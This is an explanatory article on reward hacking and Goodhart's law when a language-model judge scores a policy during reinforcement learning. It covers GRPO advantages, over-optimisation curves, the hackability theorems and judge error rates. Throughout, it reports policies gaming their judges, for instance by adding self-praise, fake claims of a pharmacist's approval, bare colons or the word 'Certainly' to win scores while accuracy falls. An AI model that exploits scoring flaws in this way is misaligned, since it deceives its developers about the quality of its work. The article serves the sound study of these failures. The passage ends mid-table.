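# Goodhart's law when a language model's scores are the training reward

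## How does a language model's score become a training signal?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the result a number, and training software adjusts the program to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, rely on this method in the later stages of training. A short rule can score the answer to a sum but not a condolence letter, so developers now often use a second language model to score work of that kind. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* and the model that scores its outputs the *judge*.

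This kind of scoring is vulnerable to Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. The usual wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart's Law*, connect this wording with her discussion of examination performance.

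Language researchers encountered this problem well before they used language models as judges. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) recounts how early work on translation and summarisation rewarded systems for using the same words as a human-written reference text. Some systems learned to produce clumsy text full of words from the reference. Measures that compared meaning reduced the problem, and researchers then began using each new measure as a reward. Gehrmann argues that a measure for evaluating text and a model for rewarding it do the same job, since both score the quality of a text.

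### One turn of the loop

Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of a blood-pressure drug that a patient could follow. One turn of training runs like this:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the prompt. They differ because the software picks each word with some randomness from the policy's probabilities.
2. The judge receives the prompt, one answer and a set of instructions, and returns a score. It does this for every answer in the group.
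3. The training software compares each score with the rest of the group. The result is the answer's *advantage*, a number for how much better or worse it scored than the others.
4. The software changes the policy's internal weights. Word choices in answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and those in answers with a negative advantage less so.
5. The changed policy writes answers to the next prompts, and the same judge scores those.

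The scale of training varies. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) uses eight answers per prompt, each up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, with two graphics processors for the policy and one for the judge. The judge usually stays frozen while the policy changes, as in the controlled runs of *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

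Because of the last step, the judge's scores on one batch affect which texts it scores in later ones. A quirk in the judge that shifts a few scores in the first round can shift many more after several hundred rounds. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this training the natural stress test for judges because the loop can amplify even small systematic biases.

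### Why a model does the scoring

The report on *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes in unusual detail how answers are scored during training. For mathematics, software compares the final answer with a known one and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs tests. Where the prompt sets constraints that a program can check, small functions check them. For general chat, which makes up about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts used to train the reasoning version, another open model, Qwen3 32B, acts as a judge and returns a score between 0 and 1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a similar split, with rules for reasoning and agent tasks and a judge for general ones. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), written criteria of the kind judges use are also part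 of the training or data pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though developers document the practice only in part.

Rules can fail even on the tasks that suit them best. A program that compares answers character by character may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. A language model can recognize the same answer in different notation, which is a reason to use one when a correct answer can be written in many forms.

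A judge's output reaches the training software in three forms. When a good reference answer is available, the judge can compare the policy's answer with it and return a verdict or a score. In *RLAR* (2026), for example, the judge's prompt contains the task, the candidate answer and a high-quality reference, and the judge assesses the candidate against the other two.

For open-ended work developers often write a *rubric*, a list of criteria with a weight for each. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) sets out the usual arithmetic. The judge answers true or false for each criterion, and

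reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights).

A rubric for the blood-pressure answer might give 5 points for the drug's effect, 3 for side effects and 2 for plain language, with a penalty of 4 for an invented dosage. An answer that covers the effect in plain language earns 7/10, or 0.7. If the judge wrongly decides that the dosage is invented, the reward drops to 0.3. Other prompts have no rubric, and the judge gives a single overall score. With one prompt in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), the judge is told to give a short explanation and then a score from 1 to 10.

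Judges can also evaluate individual parts of a piece of work. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, and in a system of several agents, a judge can identify the agent whose message caused a failure. The training software then rewards or penalises that step or agent instead of the whole output.

### From scores to advantages

A common algorithm for turning scores into updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). DeepSeek still lists it in the model card for its V4 series. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a separate network to estimate how well the policy ought to do on a prompt. GRPO uses the average of the group instead:

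Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i, rᵢ is its score, m is the group's mean score, and s is the standard deviation of the group's scores, which measures how widely they spread. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses the population form of s, which divides by the number of answers rather than by that number minus one.

If the judge accepts one of eight answers (score 1) and rejects the other seven (score 0), the mean score is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The accepted answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, about +2.65, and each rejected answer gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, about −0.38. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the push towards the accepted answer equals the combined push away from the other seven.

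| Accepted out of eight | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected | Same, without dividing by s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 and −0.125 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 and −0.875 |
| None or all | no signal | no signal | no signal |

Lopsided groups, in which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, produce the largest single advantages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the standard deviation in these groups is small, so dividing by it inflates the result. *Olmo 3* drops the division for this reason, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* also subtracts only the mean. Leaving out the division shrinks the advantages without changing their proportions within a group. In a group of eight, a lone accepted answer still gets seven times the weight of any rejected one, even if the judge accepted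 it by mistake.

To update the policy, the software divides each token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the version that wrote the answer. It multiplies this ratio by the advantage and adjusts the weights to increase the total across tokens. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move the ratio far from 1 in one update. The original algorithm also subtracts a penalty based on *KL divergence*, which measures how much the policy's output distribution differs from that of a reference copy.

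In this basic version, every token of an answer has the same advantage. *Olmo 3*'s reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens per answer, so a single score from the judge could raise or lower the probability of thousands of choices together, whether or not each one was sound. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a version in which a process reward model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones.

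### Proxy reward and true reward

The *proxy reward* is the number that training maximises, which here is the judge's score. The *true reward* is the quality that the designers want, and usually nobody observes it during training. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the two the proxy gap, and they call a reward misspecified whenever it does not rank outputs in the same order as the true reward.

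Ranking matters more than level, as a second formula makes plain. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model a judge's score as a sum:

score = true reward + bias + noise

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, so anything the scores have in common cancels. A judge that adds 0.2 to every answer's score therefore has no effect on the update. If the judge adds 0.2 only to answers that contain self-praise, those answers gain a higher advantage, and the update makes self-praise more likely. Once all eight answers in a group contain self-praise, the bonus cancels again and no longer reinforces the habit, but an answer without self-praise would still score lower than the others. *Reward hacking* means getting a high proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing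 the task. When the score is written as true reward plus bias, reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias while the true reward stalls or falls.

A search process can find such a gap without changing any model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model rated code from 1 to 5 and another repeatedly rewrote the rater's instructions, keeping whichever version produced ratings closest to a reference set. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. With nothing to grade against, the rating model returned unstructured prose, and the surrounding software recorded a default rating of 3 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the earlier ratings were, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the instructions that had no rubric. The flaw was in the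 software around the judge, so the case is better evidence about optimisation than about judges. It shows that measured error can fall even when the judge has stopped grading.

### Four assumptions behind an oracle

Treating a judge as an oracle means using its output as if it were exact, certain, repeatable and unaffected by the training it drives. Few developers would defend all four assumptions, but they are built into the basic training loop because the update receives only a number from the judge.

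The loop uses the score as if it were the quality of the response. When the score is wrong in a way that depends on some feature of the text, the policy can learn to produce that feature, which leads to reward hacking. The feature can be very simple. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which judges approved a response containing only a colon. In a group where the judge rejects seven honest attempts, that response would receive the full +2.65 advantage.

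A bare score also doesn't show how uncertain the judge was. A judge that gives "yes" a 51% probability and one that gives it 99% can output the same word. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* uses the judge's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" directly, but a system that keeps only the verdict discards them. Finer scores do not solve this by themselves. If seven answers score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, dividing by the standard deviation again gives −0.38 and +2.65, as if the judge had rejected seven and accepted one. Differences that small may mean nothing. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) tested four leading reward models on answers that ought to tie and found them oversensitive. As a result, the update can push borderline work down as hard as plainly bad work.

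A judge might not give the same score if asked again. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 averaged 87.0 on a benchmark of judging ability with single verdicts and 89.6 with a majority vote over six, a gain that could not occur if all six verdicts always agreed. This variation adds noise to the advantages. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, and that they also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty is in force. Developers can remove the variation by switching off the randomness in the judge's word choice, but the judge then repeats any wrong score, and a policy learns a consistent error more easily.

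Finally, the loop depends on the judge staying accurate while the policy trains against it. *DeepSeekMath* warned in 2024 that an old reward model may not be good enough to supervise the current policy, and its iterative version kept retraining the reward model on the policy's newer outputs. Gupta and Joshi report that a checker working without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. This was measured outside training, so it shows that accuracy depends on which model writes the answers, but not how fast accuracy falls during a run. When it does fall, the result is *over-optimisation*, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or drops. A KL penalty restrains this by keeping the policy close to its reference copy, but several recent recipes omit it. *Olmo 3* reports that removing the penalty did not lead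 to over-optimisation, but rules and tests scored about four-fifths of the prompts in its reasoning run, so this is weak evidence about runs where a judge supplies every reward.

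## Why does pushing a score higher eventually make the work worse?

A judge's score combines the reward an answer deserves with bias and noise, so training can reinforce the worse of two answers. Suppose one explanation of a blood-pressure drug deserves 0.60 but scores 0.90 because the judge is biased toward a confident tone. A better explanation deserves 0.80 but scores 0.75 because of random variation. The update then makes the worse explanation more likely. Over thousands of answers, high scores still go mostly to good work, but they also go disproportionately to answers the judge overrated.

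Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case. If true reward and error are independent and both follow bell curves, then among answers with a given score

expected true reward = average true reward + (score − average score) × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance (a measure of spread) of the true reward and E is the variance of the error. With V = 4 and E = 2, the fraction is 2/3, so an answer that scores three points above average is only two points better than average. The score overstates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better answer. Errors of this kind can't explain why true reward would ever fall.

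Quality can also fall because of how the scoring errors are distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider keeping only the answers that score above a rising threshold. If extreme errors are rare enough and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the remaining answers keeps growing. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones are not very rare, expected quality drops back to the average of all answers, because an enormous score is then most likely the result of an enormous error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the distribution determines whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful.

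Judges usually score on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 1. This bound rules out the heavy-tailed case, but quality can still fall. The favorable result requires errors that are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues concede that this seems not to hold in practice. On a bounded scale, even a modest error can determine which answers score highest.

### Four ways a measure fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the link between a goal and its proxy. All four can arise when a judge supplies the reward.

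In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for high scores selects for noise as well as quality. For example, a judge might give an answer 9 out of 10 when it would have given it 7 on a second reading, and training reinforces the 9. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting basketball players on height alone, and suggests a statistical correction that shrinks the estimate towards the average. If the judge is equally noisy on every answer, the correction predicts quality more accurately but doesn't change the answers' ranking, so training would still favor the same ones.

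In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes outputs into a range where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Among drug explanations of 50 to 300 words, longer ones may well be more useful, and a judge that scores longer answers higher does little harm. A policy trained on those scores may write 2,000 words, making the dosage hard to find. Gao and colleagues report that policies in some of their other experiments produced very long answers where a short one would have been better.

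*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Writers who know the medical literature tend to cite studies and get the facts right. If the judge rewards citations, the policy can add them without getting any more facts right.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent that responds to the measure for its own ends. Manheim and Garrabrant give the (possibly legendary) example of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Similarly, a policy scored by a judge could insert a sentence claiming that a pharmacist has approved the answer. This case is not clearly adversarial, because a policy could learn to insert that sentence by trial and error without aiming to deceive anyone. Gao and colleagues considered the models of 2022 too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that their results might no longer hold once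 models became capable of them.

These mechanisms often occur together. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues propose a common explanation, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Because one number represents many qualities, a sound proof and a fabricated one can receive the same score, and training drifts towards whichever is easier to produce. They offer the hypothesis as a framework for organising known cases.

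### The 2022 curves

Tracking true reward throughout training would take a great many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of the human raters. This "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by picking the better one in each. The team trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. These were networks trained to output a score, whereas a prompted judge works from written instructions. The team then optimised policies against the smaller models and recorded the gold model's scores for the results.

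They used two optimisation methods, *best-of-n* and reinforcement learning with PPO. In best-of-n, the policy writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing any weights. For both methods, they measured how far the resulting policy had moved from the original as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms.

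In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. The best-fitting curves were d(a − b d) for best-of-n and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning, where a and b depend on the reward model. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, so log d = a/b − 1 and the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). The example rows below use invented coefficients.

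| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in true reward at distance d | d(a − b d) | d(a − b log d) |
| Distance at the peak | a/2b | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/4b | b × exp(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | a/b | exp(a/b) |
| Example coefficients | a = 1, b = 0.25 | a = 1, b = 0.5 |
| Example peak | gain of 1.00 at d = 2 (KL 4) | gain of 1.36 at d = 2.72 (KL 7.4) |
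| Example return to the start | d = 4 (KL 16) | d = 7.39 (KL 54.6) |

In the best-of-n example, picking the best of about 147 answers gives a KL divergence of 4. Picking the best of 60,000, about 400 times as many, raises the divergence to 10 and d to 3.16. The chosen answer has a higher proxy score, but the gain drops by a third, to 0.66.

The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they checked it at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes. Distances aren't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

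Gao and colleagues link the coefficient a mainly to regressional Goodhart, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy, and b mainly to extremal Goodhart, which bends the gold score curve down. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline was gentler. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty in the reward had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

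The formula also predicts the effect of retraining the reward model during training. If training covers the distance d in k equal stretches, each with a fresh reward model, the total gain is k × (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k). Retraining therefore adds b × d × log k to the gain but does not reduce the losses reflected in a. This assumes that a and b stay the same across stretches, which the team did not test.

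The same rise and fall has since appeared with rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical prompts improved on a separate health benchmark until about step 240, when its gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, but by step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240. With science prompts, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

The work does not always improve before it gets worse. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics problems, using a prompted judge that marked each answer correct or incorrect without seeing the reference solution. In 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than four percentage points. In the worst pairing, the judge went from accepting 62% of answers to accepting nearly all of them, while accuracy fell from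 33% to 2%. The reward was bounded between 0 and 1 in every run. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained about five points, so the judge's reward explains its lack of progress in the other runs. The smaller policy made no detectable progress with either reward. Wang does not count these runs as over-optimisation in the 2022 sense, because they have no clear phase of improvement before the harm. A developer watching for a peak in true reward may therefore never see one.

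### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a reward model harder to over-optimise, but they could not find a clean law for how much harder. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible response has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a random share p of all responses suits any given prompt. The training data compare M pairs of responses. The policy has a divergence budget K, the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the developers allow. The expected gain in true reward is then at most

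σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K appears in this formula because the starting policy picks responses without regard to quality, and a policy that stays close to it can't concentrate on the best ones. The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about responses outside the comparisons. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so even a perfect learner can't exceed the mean by more than about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

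Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the maximum possible gain slowly. Suppose 1% of responses suit a given prompt. The maximum gain is 2.3σ with 600 comparisons and 4.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times the data doesn't even double it. The divergence worth allowing grows from 2.6 to 8.7. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting the divergence budget K in proportion to log(pM), where p is the share of suitable responses and M is the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves information unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

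They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained almost as much, 99.0%, and fit very slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The evidence for slow, logarithmic growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root in √log M.

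This changes the 2022 account in two ways. The safe distance now depends on how much the developers know about people's preferences, whereas the earlier work had to fit a curve to each reward model. The theory also separates the end of improvement from the start of harm. It explains why gains grow with the square root of KL divergence at first and why they stop, but it does not predict a fall in true reward. Its proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its average true reward given everything the comparisons reveal. With such a proxy, expected score and expected true reward are equal for every policy, so pushing past the limit leads to a plateau. For true reward to fall, the proxy must be wrong on average about the answers it scores highest. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) takes a different approach but similarly argues that a proxy's accuracy among high-quality responses determines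 performance.

A prompted judge fits this theory poorly. Its standards come from general training and written instructions, so there is no count of comparisons to use for M. Its scores are also unlikely to be the ideal averages the proof assumes. The bell-curve assumption is a smaller worry, because the law held in the experiments even though the gold scores departed from that curve. But the experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy. Developers who use a judge can conclude from this work that they should limit the budget, but they can't use it to determine how large the budget should be.

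### Why a safe proxy hardly exists

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define what it would mean for an imperfect reward to be safe to maximise, however hard training pushes. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if switching from some policy to another raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

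"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a cleaning robot. The true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 3, but the proxy gives 1 for each room. Switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom raises the proxy from 1 to 2 but lowers the true value from 3 to 2.5, so the proxy is hackable. If the kitchen were worth only 2, no switch between cleaning plans could raise the proxy while lowering the true value, and the crude proxy would be safe.

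That works because the robot has only eight possible plans. A language model's policy is a probability distribution over many answers, which makes safety much harder to achieve. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and a judge scores them 1, 0.5 and 0, ranking them correctly. One policy always gives the middle answer, while a second gives the best answer 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time. The second policy has a higher average score than the first (0.55 versus 0.50) but a lower average true reward (0.55 versus 0.60).

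Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A simplified version of the argument starts with mixtures of the best and worst policies in varying proportions, which form a scale. Any other policy matches some point on this scale under the true reward and some point under the proxy. If the points differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one measure and loses to it on the other, so the pair is hackable. For an unhackable pair, the points must therefore coincide for every policy, which makes the two rankings identical. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly free of randomness, are considered. With a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always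 exists.

The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a fixed reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A frozen judge that scores each answer on its own meets these conditions if answers have a maximum length, because the text so far can count as the situation. A judge that compares answers within a group breaks the reward condition, because an answer's reward then depends on the other answers. The harder condition to meet is that the set of policies must have volume, meaning that every probability can vary a little independently of the rest. A network has billions of weights but vastly more possible texts to assign probabilities to, so the policies it can represent form a set without volume. Skalse and colleagues show that infinite sets of this kind sometimes allow safe proxies and sometimes don't.

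The result also doesn't show that a hackable judge will be hacked, and Skalse and colleagues say this is far from guaranteed. In the three-answer example, a policy trained to the limit would always give the best answer, so the hackable judge would do no harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises the definition as too restrictive and proposes defining hacking as ending up with less true reward than a reference policy. The theorem does establish that a developer can't expect to make a judge safe by simplifying its criteria, however carefully, so safety has to come from limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation.

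### Where the path bends

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why true reward can rise for a while before it falls. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is an arrow, and a policy gets more reward by moving further in the arrow's direction. The angle θ between the proxy reward's arrow and the true reward's arrow measures how much the two rewards differ.

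As long as θ is under 90 degrees, moving along the proxy's arrow through the interior of the solid also raises the true reward. When the path reaches a face, it has to follow that face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

As an illustration, a walker on flat ground should go north-north-east but has been told to go east, an error of 67.5 degrees. Each kilometre walked east still brings 0.38 km of progress north-north-east. The walker then reaches a fence running from north-west to south-east, and can get further east only by following it south-east. Each kilometre along the fence gains 0.71 km eastward, down from 1 km before, and loses 0.38 km of progress north-north-east.

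This slowdown is the basis of a stopping rule. Training stops when a step's gain in proxy reward, divided by the distance moved, drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. Karwowski and colleagues prove that below this threshold, and only below it, continuing would lower some true reward within the angle θ. For the walker the threshold is sin 67.5°, or 0.92, so under this rule the walker goes east and stops at the fence.

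The rule guards against the worst case, so it can forgo real gains. If the right direction had been only 30 degrees north of east, following the fence would have gained 0.26 km per kilometre, and a walker who allowed for 67.5 degrees would have missed that gain. In tests on grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 situations, true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

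The rule is hard to apply to a language model in practice. It needs the coordinates of each policy, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^5,000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Developers could estimate the coordinates from samples, but Karwowski and colleagues warn that this may be expensive and noisy. The rule also needs an upper limit on θ, and if that limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. A walker who allowed for an error of only 30 degrees would have a threshold of 0.5 and would keep walking along the fence. Developers could estimate θ for a judge by comparing its scores with those of experts, but only on answers that already exist, and the errors that matter may be in answers the policy has not yet learned to write.

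## Which of a judge's errors does training exploit, and which does it tolerate?

A judge that accepts or rejects answers can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a wrong answer (a *false positive*) or reject a right one (a *false negative*). The damage depends on how often these mistakes happen and on whether the policy can learn to cause or avoid them.

Suppose one judge approves a random 10% of inaccurate drug explanations, and another approves the 10% that cite a clinical guideline. The two judges start with the same error rate. A policy can't learn to exploit the first judge's errors, but it can learn to cite guidelines, and the share of inaccurate answers that the second judge approves then climbs towards 100%. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong, and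 *systematic* if it also depends on the prompt or on some feature of the answer.

### Random errors and the factor J

The effect of random errors follows from a short calculation. Let FPR be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR the share of right answers that it rejects. Right answers then score 1 − FNR on average, and wrong answers score FPR. The difference is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

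Statisticians call this Youden's index, after a paper from 1950. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a coin toss has 0. A judge that accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones has a negative J.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that J sets the direction of training under GRPO. If a share p of the policy's answers is wrong, the mean score is

m = (1 − p)(1 − FNR) + p × FPR = 1 − FNR − Jp

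Subtracting m from the average scores leaves Jp for right answers and −J(1 − p) for wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation s gives average advantages of Jp/s and −J(1 − p)/s. Since p, 1 − p and s are all positive, their signs depend only on the sign of J.

When J is above zero, training makes right answers more likely, and in the idealised model accuracy climbs towards 100%. When J is zero, right and wrong answers have the same average advantage, so accuracy drifts without a trend. When J is below zero, wrong answers have the higher average advantage, so training makes them more likely. In every case the policy must already produce some right answers, because otherwise training has none to reinforce.

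According to Gupta and Joshi, the language-model verifier in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Its J is therefore 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.50. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, so its J is about 0.90.

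On a hard prompt where one of the policy's eight answers is right, the language-model verifier accepts on average 0.84 right answers and 2.35 wrong ones, so nearly three-quarters of the answers it accepts are wrong. Training still moves in the right direction, because the right answer scores on average 0.44 above the mean of 0.40, and each wrong answer scores 0.06 below it. Under a perfect judge these distances would be 0.875 and 0.125, about twice as large. Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the signal further, because the false acceptances also spread the scores out. The right answer's average advantage is about 0.90, a third of the 2.65 it would get from a perfect judge.

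Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 doubles the training steps needed. By the same arithmetic, this estimate is about right for prompts the policy answers correctly half the time, but too low for hard ones.

### How much random error has training survived?

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of held-out problems before training. After 1,410 updates it solved 20.8% with unaltered verdicts, 18.6% with a J of 0.7 and 13.4% with a J of 0. With a J of −0.1 it solved 0.16%.

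Runs with the same J could end at different accuracies. At a J of 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives but only 14.6% when all were false positives. The formula for the advantages may explain the difference. While most answers are wrong, false positives are frequent and make s larger, which shrinks every advantage. At this model's starting accuracy, the predicted gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is more than twice as large with false negatives as with false positives. Once most answers are right, the formula predicts a larger gap with false positives.

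The theory also predicts that random errors slow training without changing where it ends, provided J is positive. The evidence for this is weaker. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tested the prediction on school mathematics with models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the noisy runs were still less accurate when training stopped, even with much more computation. The extra computation went into sampling more answers per prompt, however, so much longer training might still close the gap. With a KL penalty, the theory does predict a lasting loss. The push from the reward shrinks as J falls, while the penalty's pull towards the reference copy does not, so the policy settles closer to where it started.

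Gupta and Joshi's survey describes an experiment in which training tolerated reversed rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes the overall J 0.2. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Reversing half the rewards stopped it from learning, as expected when J is 0.

There are exceptions in both directions:

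- Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, although its J of 0.4 should only have slowed it down.
- Flipping 10% of individual scores cost between 3.0 and 4.7 points in another experiment, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups cost less than 2. One likely reason is that a group of eight wrong answers gives no signal if all eight scores flip together, but gives a false signal if only one does.
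- *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026) calls this kind of training highly sensitive to noise. Random flips cost its models between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Those runs used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of data, and left out the clipping rule. A short test with clipping restored recovered about 6 points.
- Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from entirely random rewards, against 29.1 from correct ones. Models from other families gained little or got worse.

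Researchers still disagree about what caused the last result. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark's problems, and another is that clipping reinforces habits the model already had. Either way, an improvement in a Qwen model is poor evidence that its reward was informative. A Qwen model is used in 44 of the survey's 46 studies that train a policy.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

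Real checkers seldom err at random. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), the audit of rewritten mathematics answers mentioned earlier, reports that whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of one checker's failures. It also reports that another checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

Egashira and colleagues studied such errors by training models to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, a task where software can calculate the true reward exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four answers to each. In each run they added one flaw to an otherwise perfect checker. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new problems after training. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% and OLMo 16.2% at the sampling setting used in training.

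| Flaw added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
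| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
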